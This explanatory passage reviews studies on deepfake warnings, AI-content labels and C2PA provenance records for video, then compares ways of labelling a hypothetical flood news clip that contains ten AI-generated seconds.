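The specific warning helped, but nearly half of the participants still relied on the confession. In another of the three experiments, an AI-generated influencer who promoted a vegan diet confessed to eating meat, and a specific warning reduced the share of participants who relied on the confession from 87.5% to 56.0%. About half of the participants who agreed that the video was a deepfake still used it as evidence.

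The characters were fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. But the pattern held in a larger experiment. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people in Britain with a deepfake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the effect of the accusation but didn't remove it.

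People may remember that a video was labelled and still be influenced by it. According to a summary of *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, participants recalled 93.8% of the time that a statement had come from a labelled deepfake of President Biden.

The general warning in the bribery experiment made people less likely to think the official guilty, but no more likely to think the video was fake. A vague notice can therefore weaken genuine evidence without exposing forgeries. When the researchers specifically warned that a real recording of the confession was a deepfake, the share of people who relied on it also fell, from 89.7% to 65.8%.

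Most participants who believed a video was fake cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and fewer mentioned the warning. Inspecting the video may not help them much, since *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that warnings don't enable people to find the flaws by looking more closely.

An advertising study offers the best evidence on when to show a label. The research company MediaScience tested video advertisements with four different AI labels and with none on 900 US respondents, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers*. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that text shown for the first three seconds raised awareness of AI by 28%, and text shown throughout raised it by 36%. An icon shown throughout was the least effective label, although 42% of respondents preferred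 it, so preference may not have matched effectiveness, as in the design study.

MediaScience also found that the labels didn't harm the advertisements' performance. It has an interest in that result because it ran the study with its own AI video platform, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. The awareness figures raise less concern, but viewers of an advertisement rarely have to decide whether an event really happened.

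### What the video studies leave out

The table compares the main studies of video with the largest one on news photographs.

| Study | Medium | Sample | Record or label | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman and colleagues | Video | 1,456 in the survey | Source confirmed or unconfirmed | About half to two thirds understood it, but most of them read more into it |
| Feng and colleagues | Seven images, two videos | 595 | C2PA history | Trust fell for composites and broken records |
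| Hughes and colleagues | YouTube videos | 12 | Users' citations on a timeline | Participants found it useful |
| Ide and colleagues | Images, video and audio | 28 | Platforms' AI labels | Many people missed them |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Video | 673 in three experiments | Warning before a deepfake | Influence fell but remained |
| Spearing and colleagues | Video | 1,250 in the first experiment | Warning before a deepfake | Influence fell but remained |
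| MediaScience, reported by TV Technology | Video advertisements | 900 | AI label, varied in timing and form | Text shown throughout raised awareness most |
| Trattner and colleagues | News images | 6,114 | C2PA details | Trust in the outlet rose |

Researchers have tested AI labels and warnings on video with reasonably large samples. *This Video Was Made by AI* (Lau) describes research in which disclosure on short videos increased engagement but lowered viewers' opinion of their quality. There is much less evidence on signed records. None of the studies in the table gave viewers a C2PA record that changed from one part of a video to the next, or measured whether such a record helped them tell the real parts from the generated ones.

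In *Timing Matters*, Gunasekara, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people a correction before, during or after a misleading short video. But a provenance label may only report that software made the pictures, without rebutting a claim as a correction does.

Bitmovin, like Qualabs, has built a trial player that checks Content Credentials during playback, but there is still no settled way to explain the results to viewers. *Media Integrity and Authentication* lists how to communicate mixtures of authentic and synthetic material as a subject for further research.

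### A clip with ten generated seconds

Suppose the newspaper publishes a 60-second vertical video about the flood. The first 30 seconds are the photographer's signed footage of the street. The next 10 are an AI-generated reconstruction of a dam giving way, and the last 20 return to the signed footage. The editing program has recorded where each part begins and ends. A good display would make it clear to viewers that a camera recorded the street but not the dam.

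| Display | What a viewer could learn | What a viewer could wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| One label throughout: "Contains AI-generated video" | AI made some of the clip | The flooded street is fake too |
| A coloured band on the timeline from 0:30 to 0:40 | Exactly which part is generated | The band marks an advertisement, or somebody has verified everything outside it |
| "AI-generated" on the picture from 0:30 to 0:40 | The dam scene is generated | The dam scene is real, if they miss the label |

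The single label is the easiest to provide and the hardest to miss. YouTube's current design would produce one, because it labels realistic videos the same way whether AI generated them or meaningfully altered them. But, like Meta's "AI info" label on photographs, it doesn't distinguish this clip from one that AI generated entirely. An official who wanted to deny the flood could cite the newspaper's own label as evidence that the clip was fake.

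A single positive label would be worse. "Taken with a camera" is true of five sixths of the clip, but it would also present the only scene that no camera recorded as camera footage. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) argues that a label should let people recognise a mixture of human and AI work at first glance. A percentage such as "17% AI-generated" would do that, but viewers still wouldn't know that the 17% included the dam, which might be the only part they remembered.

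According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, the EU's code of practice proposes a second, more detailed layer of information about what was manipulated, possibly behind a common EU icon. That layer could identify the dam scene, but only to viewers who opened it.

The timeline marker is more precise and warns viewers before the generated part begins. It would suit a long video on a computer, or an editor checking footage. In a vertical feed, the timeline is often a thin line or hidden, and a coloured band on it has no obvious meaning. The implied truth effect could also occur within a single video. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found that seeing labelled images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, so a ten-second marker might make the other 50 seconds seem more authentic too. That would be harmless here, because the photographer's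 phone signed those 50 seconds. But if they came from an unsigned drone video, viewers would be trusting footage with no recorded origin.

The label on the generated part makes the clearest connection between the words and the pictures, but viewers have less time to see it. Suppose someone glances at the label's position at random moments, once every 20 seconds on average. This is an invented figure. The chance of at least one glance during a label that lasts d seconds is

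P = 1 − e^(−d/20)

which is 39% for ten seconds and 95% for the full minute. A label that suddenly appears would probably attract more attention than this, so the real gap may be smaller. Some viewers would still look away, and someone who skipped to 0:38 would have only two seconds to read it.

The newspaper would probably do best to combine two of these displays. The video could open with "Includes a 10-second AI reconstruction" and then show "AI-generated" over the dam scene. The newspaper should also put the second label in the pixels, so that it remains if someone clips those ten seconds and reposts them. C2PA's objection to putting its own icon in the pixels matters less here, because pasting an "AI-generated" label onto a fake wouldn't make it look credible, though someone could paste one onto real footage to discredit it.

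An experiment could compare these displays by asking viewers how strongly they believe that a camera recorded each scene. The useful measure would be the difference between the two answers:

S = belief in the street footage − belief in the dam footage

If a single label lowered both beliefs from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale, S would stay at zero, and people would be more sceptical but no better informed. If a label on the generated part lowered only belief in the dam footage, from 6 to 3, S would rise to 3.

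Sound complicates even the combined display. Suppose the phone's recording of people shouting continues under the ten seconds of generated pictures. Viewers who see "AI-generated" may assume the shouting is artificial too, although the phone recorded it. "AI-generated pictures, original sound" would be accurate, but it takes longer to read, and a blind viewer would need to hear it spoken over the shouting.
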